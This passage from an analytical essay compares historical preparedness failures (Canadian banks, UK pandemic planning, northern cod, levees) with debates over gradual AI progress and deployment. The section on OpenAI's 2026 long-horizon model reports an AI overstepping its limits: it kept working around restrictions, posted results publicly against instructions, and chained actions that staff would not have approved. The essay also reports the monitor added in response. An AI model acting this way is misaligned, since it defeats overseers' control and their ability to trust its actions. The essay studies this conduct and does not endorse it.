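Canada had the same quiet decades before 2008 as the United States, but its regulator limited banks' total assets to about 20 times their capital, however low the modeled risk of those assets was. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis. Canada also had stricter mortgage lending and a few large, closely supervised banks, so the limit doesn't fully explain the difference. The American crisis had other causes too, including credit-rating firms that were paid by the companies whose products they rated. Calm made risky borrowing look safe and reduced the capital that some rules required,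 but a country with firmer rules could go through the same calm with much less damage.

### Why Britain's pandemic plans did not fit COVID-19

British officials were aware of the risk of a pandemic before COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Yet by June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 British deaths involving COVID-19.

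Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Her evidence makes it possible to separate three explanations for the country's lack of preparedness: complacency after earlier escapes, planning for the wrong scenario, and a shortage of money and staff.

Britain had been lucky. According to Hallett, it had only one confirmed infection in the SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2003 and three in the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 killed 457 people in Britain by the official count, and the country didn't need many of the vaccines and masks it had stockpiled. Hallett thinks this mild pandemic gave the government, to some extent, a false sense of security.

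The government's behaviour afterwards partly supports her. It published a pandemic strategy in 2011 and had not updated it when COVID-19 arrived. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers found that Britain's plans and resources could not cope, and that participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of the written plans. The ministerial committee responsible discussed the exercise in February 2017 and never met again. By June 2020, the government had not finished acting on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons.

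But complacency about the size of the danger can't fully explain why the work slowed down. In 2019, officials used a worst-case scenario in which influenza killed 820,000 people, and their written estimate of the risk stayed high during the slowdown. The research on near misses would lead us to expect this pattern, but a staff shortage could also have produced it.

The choice of scenario also weakened preparedness. In the same 2019 assessment, officials expected any new infectious disease other than influenza to infect about 2,000 people and kill about 200. They based this scenario on SARS, which was deadly but didn't spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. They therefore had one plan for a disease that would infect half the population and another for a disease that a few specialist hospital units could handle, but COVID-19 fell between the two.

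The influenza plan also assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading. It was meant to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. It contained no plan for mass testing or lockdowns, and no rehearsal tested them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 struck, told the inquiry that assuming the spread could not be stopped was a bigger error than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, though he had been in charge of it since July 2018.

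Mengesha and colleagues emphasise a different mistake, that planners failed to anticipate people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. This explanation seems incomplete, because a plan based on influenza should have allowed for such spread. Hallett's list of past outbreaks records widespread infection without symptoms in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but not in SARS. The plan's clearest omission was any serious attempt to stop the disease.

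Money and staff were also short. The National Health Service ran at full capacity every winter, so it had little room for a surge of patients. From 2018, the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board working on influenza did not meet for a year. But the health department had already paused its work on quarantine in 2016, and Hallett concluded that the lessons from Cygnus would have been late anyway. One minister argued that Yellowhammer had helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and improved the government's knowledge of supply chains.

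An official told the inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to put off other work. Pandemics had caused Britain little harm, but the government was busy with other emergencies, so scarce attention may explain part of the neglect.

More money or more fear of influenza would probably have given Britain more hospital beds and larger stockpiles, but not a system for testing and tracing millions of people. Planning for the wrong scenario therefore explains the most distinctive failure, the lack of such a system. Complacency helps to explain why nobody reconsidered that scenario for nine years, and the shortage of staff explains why even the influenza plan remained unfinished.

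In 2015, South Korea gained experience that Britain lacked, when one traveller brought the coronavirus disease MERS from the Middle East. The government quarantined about 17,000 people during the outbreak that followed. South Korea then built up its isolation wards and a network of public and private laboratories, and in January 2020 it responded quickly to COVID-19. British officials had discussed the Korean outbreak in a 2016 rehearsal called Exercise Alice and listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a study of quarantine. The health department assigned none of the actions to anyone and never produced the paper.

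This comparison is close to the best test of the argument about calm, because the two governments had similar information but different experiences. South Korea also differs from Britain in its laws, geography and politics, so the outbreak may not explain everything. A bad experience doesn't guarantee preparation. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, but the country's auditor general found in 2021 that its public health agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19.

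### The cod that seemed to be recovering

People have fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for about five centuries. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a paper for Canada's parliament, reports that the yearly catch was about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950. Then large foreign trawlers arrived. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978.

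Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977. The fish began to recover, and the government adopted a policy of catching only about 16 percent of the available stock each year. Companies and fishermen borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. In 1982, a government task force expected Canada's quota to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The figures looked reassuring for most of the decade.

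| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Total catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1980 | 180 | 176 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

The Canadian government closed the fishery in July 1992. By then, the weight of fish old enough to spawn had fallen to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. The fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs. The government announced a two-year ban but did not lift it until 2024.

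A common explanation is that steady catches hid the decline. Scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from catch rates, meaning how much fish a boat caught for a given amount of effort. This works well if half as many fish means half the catch rate. But cod gather in dense shoals, and a crew with sonar can keep finding the shoals that remain. Fisheries scientists describe the relationship with an equation:

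catch rate = q × N^β

N is the number of fish, q measures how easily boats catch them, and β measures how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If the stock falls by 75 percent, the catch rate falls by 75 percent when β is 1, by 50 percent when β is 0.5, and by only 24 percent when β is 0.2.

According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of research survey trawls that caught very little cod rose from 76 percent in 1981 to 97 percent in 1992. The share that hit a dense shoal stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992 and then fell to zero. A crew that knew where to find the dense shoals could have kept making good catches almost until the surveys stopped finding any.

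But there were other signs, because catch rates were steady only for some fleets. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that fishermen working near the coast reported falling catch rates between 1980 and 1991. Rates fell by 40 percent for traps and 75 percent for gillnets, even though fishing effort increased. Many of these fishermen were questioning the official view of the stock in the mid-1980s.

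The link between misleading catch rates and the collapse is also disputed. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock using only data from research ships. He agreed that commercial catch rates had inflated the estimates for some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size had contributed significantly to the collapse.

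How officials responded once they learned of the mistake may matter more. Government scientists Baird, Bishop and Murphy write that the overestimate became apparent in the autumn of 1988. In January 1989, scientists advised that the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to keep fishing at the intended rate. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to limit job losses. In 1990, the government also rejected an independent panel's call for a further cut that year. Boats caught about 622,000 tonnes from 1989 to 1991, nearly 250,000 more than three years at 125,000 would have allowed.

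Calm therefore contributed to the collapse. In the early 1980s, it supported forecasts that were far too high. It also encouraged people to invest in boats and plants, which made a large cut more painful when scientists asked for one. But from 1989 onwards, the main problem was that ministers chose to act slowly despite the warning. Foreign boats also kept fishing just outside Canadian waters.

Schijns, Froese and colleagues stress in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* that the cod stock collapsed within a few decades of industrial trawling, after about 500 years of sustainable fishing. The long record was a good guide to what small boats with hooks could take, but it contained no information about trawlers. Past safety was misleading because the technology had changed, and it could have misled people even if no one had become careless.

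### Do levees draw people onto flood plains?

A levee prevents small floods, which makes the land behind it seem safe. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that this encourages people to build there, which increases the damage when a larger flood comes. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of flooding each year and a flood would destroy $10 million of property, for an average loss of $1 million a year. A levee reduces the chance to 1 percent, but if people then build until $150 million of property is at risk, the average loss rises to $1.5 million a year. Residents also have far fewer floods to remind them of the danger.

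American rules have strengthened this effect. The national flood insurance programme treats a levee as adequate if it can hold back a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and people behind such a levee generally don't have to buy flood insurance. Yet over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one larger flood is about 26 percent.

In the Natomas basin, near Sacramento in California, officials accepted improved levees as adequate in the late 1990s, and builders put up thousands of houses. Engineers later found the levees were weaker than people had thought, and new flood maps all but stopped building from 2008 to 2015. This sequence fits White's argument, but it doesn't show how many of the houses were built because of the levees. Cities often build levees where they already expect to grow, so a simple comparison of places with and without levees exaggerates the effect.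 The case for some effect is strongest where the rules change once a levee is built, as they did in Natomas.

People can live behind flood defences for decades without neglecting them, as the Dutch have. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government set far stricter standards, and since 1996 the law has required regular inspections of the main defences, whether or not there has been a recent flood. But the Dutch also had frequent reminders of the danger, including in 1995, when high rivers led about 250,000 people to evacuate.

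### Two systems that kept learning

Aviation is a well-known example of an industry that learns during quiet periods. In December 1974, a TWA aircraft approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning everyone else.

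In 1976, the American government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reported them promptly. People have submitted more than two million reports. The system gives staff a reason to report problems even when there hasn't been an accident, so people can learn from them without waiting for a crash.

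American airlines then became very safe. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, they had no comparable disaster for almost 16 years. Better engines, cockpit warnings and training also helped, so reporting was only part of the reason.

The run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 records of planes and helicopters coming close around the airport in just over three years, including 85 very close encounters. The aviation regulator had this data but had not acted on the pattern. Even an industry that carefully records near misses can become used to them if nobody has both the job of spotting trends and the power to change routes.

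The Montreal Protocol deals with a slower danger. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol, which governments signed in 1987, originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Later evidence showed that this cut was too small.

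The Montreal Protocol made it fairly easy to tighten limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries could then speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed by agreement or, if that failed, by a qualified majority vote. The change became binding on all members about six months later, without each parliament having to approve it again. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that countries had to ratify. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

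Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol amid public alarm. In 1985, British scientists had announced a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, though its cause was not yet certain. The alarm made agreement easier. It also helped that a few companies made most CFCs and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. But the protocol's review dates and voting rules let governments tighten the limits later without needing another shock each time.

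### The failures people remember

People remember banks that collapsed and fisheries that closed, but few write about agencies that handled a shock well after a calm decade. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often calm causes failure.

Studying only the institutions that failed can make calm periods look dangerous even when they made no difference. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 agencies have had a calm decade and 100 have not. If nine of the calm agencies and one of the others then fail badly, 90 percent of the failures follow a calm decade, but both groups have the same 1 percent failure rate.

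Unlike the accounts of British pandemic planning and northern cod, the banking study largely avoids this problem because it includes the years when nothing happened.

Successful preparation is also hard to recognise, because the record may look the same whether an official prevented a disaster or prepared for one that was never coming. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong that day. People still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, partly because some countries that spent much less also had few problems.

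### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The clearest similarity is with bank capital rules. A threshold or review date based on the last few years of AI progress resembles a bank's risk model that uses only the last year's prices. Both work well until conditions change. Steady AI progress could also lead hospitals, banks and governments to rely more on AI and let go of the staff who could take over if it failed. A sudden change would then do more damage, just as a flood does more damage after people have built behind a levee.

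In Minsky's theory, quiet years lead people to borrow more, and the borrowing helps cause the crisis. Steady AI progress, by contrast, does not by itself make a jump in ability more likely. The evidence from banking therefore supports the claim that calm weakens preparation more than it supports any claim that calm will cause such a jump.

Planners in past cases also had more precedents to learn from than AI planners do. Hallett lists 11 major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, so officials could have seen that influenza was not the only threat. AI has never advanced by several years of general progress at once, so planners can't use an earlier jump to estimate the likely speed or effects of a future one. Aviation's methods work better for frequent, similar mistakes, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, than for an event that has never happened before.

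Another difference is access to independent evidence. Canada had its own research ships, so government scientists could check what fishing companies reported. People outside an AI company usually see only the models it releases. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were closer to a research survey, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

AI may differ from these historical cases most in its speed. Canada closed the cod fishery three and a half years after the 1989 warning. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would double nearly 12 times in that period. Even under the Montreal Protocol, which governments could tighten unusually quickly, a change took about six months to become binding.

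## Does gradual progress prepare society better than a rougher path would?

Many AI developers think smooth progress is the best preparation available, because people who live with each new system learn to handle the next one. OpenAI has argued for this at length, and its experience in 2026 provides evidence both for and against it.

### OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps

In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one. It said a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy, pass regulations and work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. It also argued that planning without experience is hard because most expert predictions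 about AI have been wrong. The company hoped that releasing weaker versions first would avoid situations where people have only one chance to get something right.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasons that if AGI came in one step, developers could only practise for that moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. If AGI comes as part of a series, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps.

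The argument for gradual progress is that it gives society time to adapt and exposes flaws while models are still weak. A school whose students start using a weak essay-writing chatbot has time to change its exams before a strong one arrives. Users also find flaws that testers didn't think of, and a flaw in a weak model usually does less damage.

Kulveit's point about intermediate systems supports OpenAI's case, since such systems give people more than one try at making AI safe. His *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" without them. In that world, weak AI can't kill anyone, but it can't help with alignment (making AI do what people intend) either. Strong AI could help, but would kill people by default if its goals were wrong. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that in a continuous takeoff, developers could deal with deceptive systems as they appear, instead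 of having to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions.

OpenAI's case for gradual release allows for progress speeding up near the end. In 2023 the company said that it expected even a slow transition to go quickly in its final stages, and that developers might need to slow down together at critical points. It also said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. The 2025 statement adds that the company might limit some models to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

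### The dispute over GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released a partial version later and the full model some months after that. The 2025 statement presents this as the kind of caution that suits a world where AGI arrives suddenly.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about the GPT-2 release, rejected this account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that the release was an early example of iterative deployment. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and he said none of its caution depended on expecting a jump. He feared the new account would create a burden of proof requiring overwhelming evidence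 of imminent danger before the company would hold anything back.

Brundage was defending a more cautious form of gradual release. He feared a rule that would require overwhelming evidence of danger to justify caution. A record of harmless releases can't provide that evidence, so under such a rule each one would make it harder to argue for caution about the next, much as in Bostrom's story about ever smarter machines.

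Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Faster progress makes it harder to keep the changes minor. If a company releases a model every six months, each model's time horizon is about 1.8 times the previous one's at METR's older estimate of the pace, but about 3.2 times at its recent estimate. Releasing a model about every three months would restore the smaller steps, but people would have half as long to learn from each model.

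*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a different criticism, though it gives one author's opinion and not MIRI's official view. The author notes that OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and expects this transformation to begin within a few years. Being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make it manageable.

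The author also thinks OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards, because a company that believes its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. OpenAI hopes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but admits that nobody has proved this. An AI able to solve the problem might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are, if they differ at all.

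This is a strong objection to relying on trial and error at the most dangerous levels. It is a weaker objection to releasing models that clearly can't cause a catastrophe, because people learn things from those models that they would struggle to learn from theory. However, it is hard to know when a model no longer belongs in that group.

### Which lessons carry over to a different kind of system?

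A lesson from one system helps with the next only if the cause of the problem remains. Office workers who paste confidential files into one chatbot will probably do the same with another, so a company that learns to prevent this can keep applying the lesson. Lessons about how a model behaves are less reliable. Kulveit notes that one could assume continuity in one respect without assuming it in others, so a model might be only slightly more capable than the last but fail in a new way. OpenAI similarly concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

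OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. When a limited group inside OpenAI used the model under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed.

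When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, it posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, each action could look acceptable by itself, but together they led to something staff would not have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. Staff then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention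 over the next several weeks.

Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly count this as a success. The failures appeared in limited use, the company could stop them, and it learned things its tests had missed. Critics can point out that the company's experience with earlier models had not prepared it for this one. Those models had made the restrictions look stronger than they were, because they stopped before finding the weak points.

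The pause also couldn't reverse the method's release. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post describing it, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was just a better way to train a small language model, so its spread did no harm, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled dangerous information either.

All of this happened among OpenAI's staff. It is good evidence for trying a model on a small, closely watched group first, but not for the claim that public releases help society adapt. The public learned of the failures only after the company had built new safeguards and restored access.

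### Can slow adoption soften a jump?

AI's effects might arrive gradually even if its abilities jumped. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a better model removes only some of them.

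One of their examples is software that predicts people's behaviour to inform important decisions, such as by estimating the risk that someone will commit another crime. They found about 50 such uses, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer methods are harder to check for safety. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but people were using it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

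In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

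If they are right, a jump in AI's abilities would affect most people gradually, and institutions would have time to respond. They still want serious reforms, and they call resilience, the capacity to cope with developments that nobody foresaw, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The AI Futures Project doubts that adoption will be slow where it matters most. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, rather than cautious hospitals and courts. It cites one survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The adopters that matter most to its forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would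 do little to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

The two sides are partly counting different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user in a survey but adds very little to the share of working hours spent using AI. More recent evidence fits less well with the claim that safety worries slow adoption in high-stakes work. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure, faster than people can safeguard against the risks.

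Slow adoption helps more with some dangers than others. It should give labour ministries more time, since most employers have to reorganise before they can replace many workers. But it does little against cyberattacks or an intelligence explosion, which need only a few capable users.

### Four paths to the same capability

All four paths below reach the same dangerous capability at about the same date.

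| Path | What people learn | When they learn it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth throughout | How each system fails and how people use it | All along, but with less time for each lesson if the pace rises | Many small harms, and perhaps complacency |
| Smooth, then a jump | How weak systems behave, but little about strong ones | Mostly early, then too late | Low for years, then possibly very high |
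| Rough, with warning shots | Which defences fail, and that severe harm is possible | After each shock | Harm to the victims, and perhaps hasty or misguided rules |
| Early jump | That trends can break, and how institutions cope | While AI is still fairly weak | Disruption for which nobody has prepared |

Suppose the dangerous capability is 100 on some scale, and AI goes from zero to 100 in ten years. On the smooth path it gains ten points a year, so people have five years of experience with systems above 50. On the path with a late jump, it gains five points a year for nine years and the other 55 in the last year, so people have less than a year. If it instead jumps to 50 by the end of the second year and then climbs steadily, they have eight years.

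An early jump therefore has advantages over a late one, because it gives people more time with fairly strong systems and shows them that the trend can break. But it may do serious damage, and officials can't choose it. They also can't tell from the first nine years whether they are on a slow smooth path or the path with a late jump. OpenAI's argument is about the benefits of the smooth path, so people who rely on that argument have to be right about which path they are on.

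A less obvious weakness of the smooth path is that no single step clearly calls for a halt and a careful check. Two earlier physics projects had an obvious threshold, and scientists assessed the dangers before crossing it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had scientists review the possible dangers of its largest particle collider before switching it on. If an AI company makes 20 releases and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, even though no individual release looks especially reckless.

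### Was COVID-19 a rehearsal for a slow takeoff?

A smooth path helps only if people use the time it gives them. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) considers whether they would, using the pandemic as a test case. A slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Governments had all of these opportunities with COVID-19. They had experience of SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to build up protective equipment and testing. As late as March 2020, many people called the virus overblown or "just like the flu". The post concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

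The comparison is open to dispute. The virus appeared suddenly and spread around the world within months, which looks more like a fast takeoff than like AI's step-by-step improvement so far. The years of warnings before 2020 look more like a slow takeoff, but a mild epidemic doesn't turn into a severe one the way a weak model leads to a strong one. Developers can also decide not to build a dangerous system, a choice health officials don't have about the appearance of a new disease.

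AI also advances more slowly than COVID-19 spread. Most governments took about two months to act on the virus, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. If cases double every three days, two months allows about 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase. At METR's recent estimate, AI's time horizon grows by only about half in two months. A response that was disastrously slow for a virus might therefore be fast enough for AI. But full hospitals forced governments to act on COVID-19, and there may be nothing as visible to force them to act on AI.

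There is some evidence that governments learn by practice, though experience seems to have made them faster without always leading them to choose better measures. A later comment on the post suggests that governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. But Britain delayed a lockdown when the Alpha variant spread, partly because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas, and several countries banned travel when Omicron was already spreading there.

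### Do warning shots teach the right lesson?

Some people expect a warning shot to correct any complacency the calm years have caused. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 shows how strong the effect can be. Americans already had reason to take Soviet technology seriously, since the Soviet Union had built hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but they took it much more seriously after Sputnik. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled.

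But Sputnik led to a race. A frightening demonstration of AI could do the same if each government or company concluded that it had to build such a system before its rivals. Warning shots can also encourage restraint. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to limit nuclear testing. Both governments saw that they shared a danger, whereas many Americans had mainly taken Sputnik as a sign that they were behind.

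People may also respond to a warning shot by fixing the fault without addressing its cause. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, a government might order hospitals to repair one piece of software without asking how quickly the next model will find another flaw. A treacherous turn might also come without any warning shot.

The value of a warning shot depends heavily on the lesson people draw from it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the main danger will cause 100 units of harm if institutions are unprepared and 20 if they are prepared, and that on a smooth path they have a 30 percent chance of being prepared. The expected harm is 76. If a warning shot raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected harm falls to 60, so the warning shot is a net benefit if it does less than 16 units of harm itself. Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the warning shot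 instead sets off a race, which cuts the chance of being prepared to 10 percent. The overall chance of being prepared is then 40 percent and the expected harm is 68, so the warning shot is a net benefit only if it does less than eight units of harm.

There is little evidence about which of these cases is more realistic. South Korea responded well to COVID-19 after its MERS outbreak, but Canada prepared poorly after SARS. A rougher path could prepare society better, but these examples don't show that it usually would.

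### Can preventing small failures make a later one worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures might be harmful because they delay failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet might only break some bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

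Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain to happen, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't adopt safety measures. They treat it as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, and they invite readers to decide which premise to reject.

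The first premise is the weakest. Suppose AI without a certain safety measure is sure to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. With the measure, any disaster comes later and kills 30,000. If the later disaster is certain, the measure triples the deaths. But if the measure has a 70 percent chance of preventing any disaster, the expected number of deaths falls to 9,000. In this example, the measure is worth having if its chance of preventing disaster is above two-thirds.

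Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get good enough. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and reliability gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. A powerful system can also do great damage without being precise. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if people keep building more powerful AI without limit, but people could also stop.

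The second and third premises don't hold for every measure either. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the cliff might help the climber even if she went higher, because she could grab one as she fell. A monitor that can interrupt an AI system is similar because it can prevent a failure and limit the damage. Even a measure that only delays failure gives people time to find a better one.

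They also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, the same measures make every later climb worse for the same reason. This assumes the climber keeps taking the same risks after she falls, but a fall could lead her to change her method or give up climbing.

A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. A measure is dangerous if it prevents the small failures that people would notice but not the large ones, much as a levee stops only minor floods. Training a model to avoid the misbehaviour its testers look for could have this effect if the underlying cause remained. Developers can reduce the problem by recording the small failures they prevent.

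### Why accidents are a bad way to learn

None of this is a reason to want accidents or to leave a known fault in place as a lesson. The victims would not have agreed to suffer for a lesson that others might ignore. Whoever allowed an accident also couldn't control its size, especially if the faulty software ran in thousands of places at once. In the example with invented numbers, a warning shot was worth the harm only if it was small and had the right effect, and nobody could guarantee either.

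People can learn many of the same lessons with less harm. OpenAI learned from its long-running model because it used the model in a limited setting and could pause it. Pilots report mistakes that harmed nobody. Exercises can show an agency which of its plans would fail, and officials can study accidents in other countries or industries. These methods may be less persuasive than a disaster, and institutions can ignore the lessons, as Britain did after its pandemic exercises. But an institution that doesn't act on a failed exercise needs someone with the duty and the power to make it act, and an accident would not necessarily provide that.

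## Have governments, AI companies and the public planned for continuity?

The second step of the claim is that a steady record of AI progress leads institutions to expect steady progress to continue. Their published plans offer a test of this, because anyone who sets a threshold, a testing schedule or a review date has to guess how fast AI will change. Google DeepMind stated its guess unusually explicitly in 2025.

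### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability rises smoothly with the inputs to research, though not necessarily over time. Their safeguards therefore only have to hold against abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than against an arbitrarily powerful AI. They can extrapolate from recent trends, test their methods on each new model and fix what fails. For example, they can strengthen the closed environments in which they run models before any model can copy itself out.

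As a result, their planning horizon is fairly short. In the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah, who heads this work, says he usually looks between three months and five years ahead. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Shah also expects to see problems coming.

The plans can cope with sudden improvements only if they are small, rare and narrow. An improvement is too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Improvements must also be rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense. If a model suddenly becomes excellent at only one thing, its other weaknesses will probably still stop it from carrying out a dangerous plan.

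The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergent abilities and found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to over 90 percent accuracy in one step. In the two cases they describe, that step was a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. But attackers are a greater risk than the condition implies, because they can keep retrying with an unreliable model until it succeeds once.

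Shah and colleagues also raise a problem that no testing schedule can solve. Someone outside the company might discover a better way to use a model that is already public. Many users would then suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

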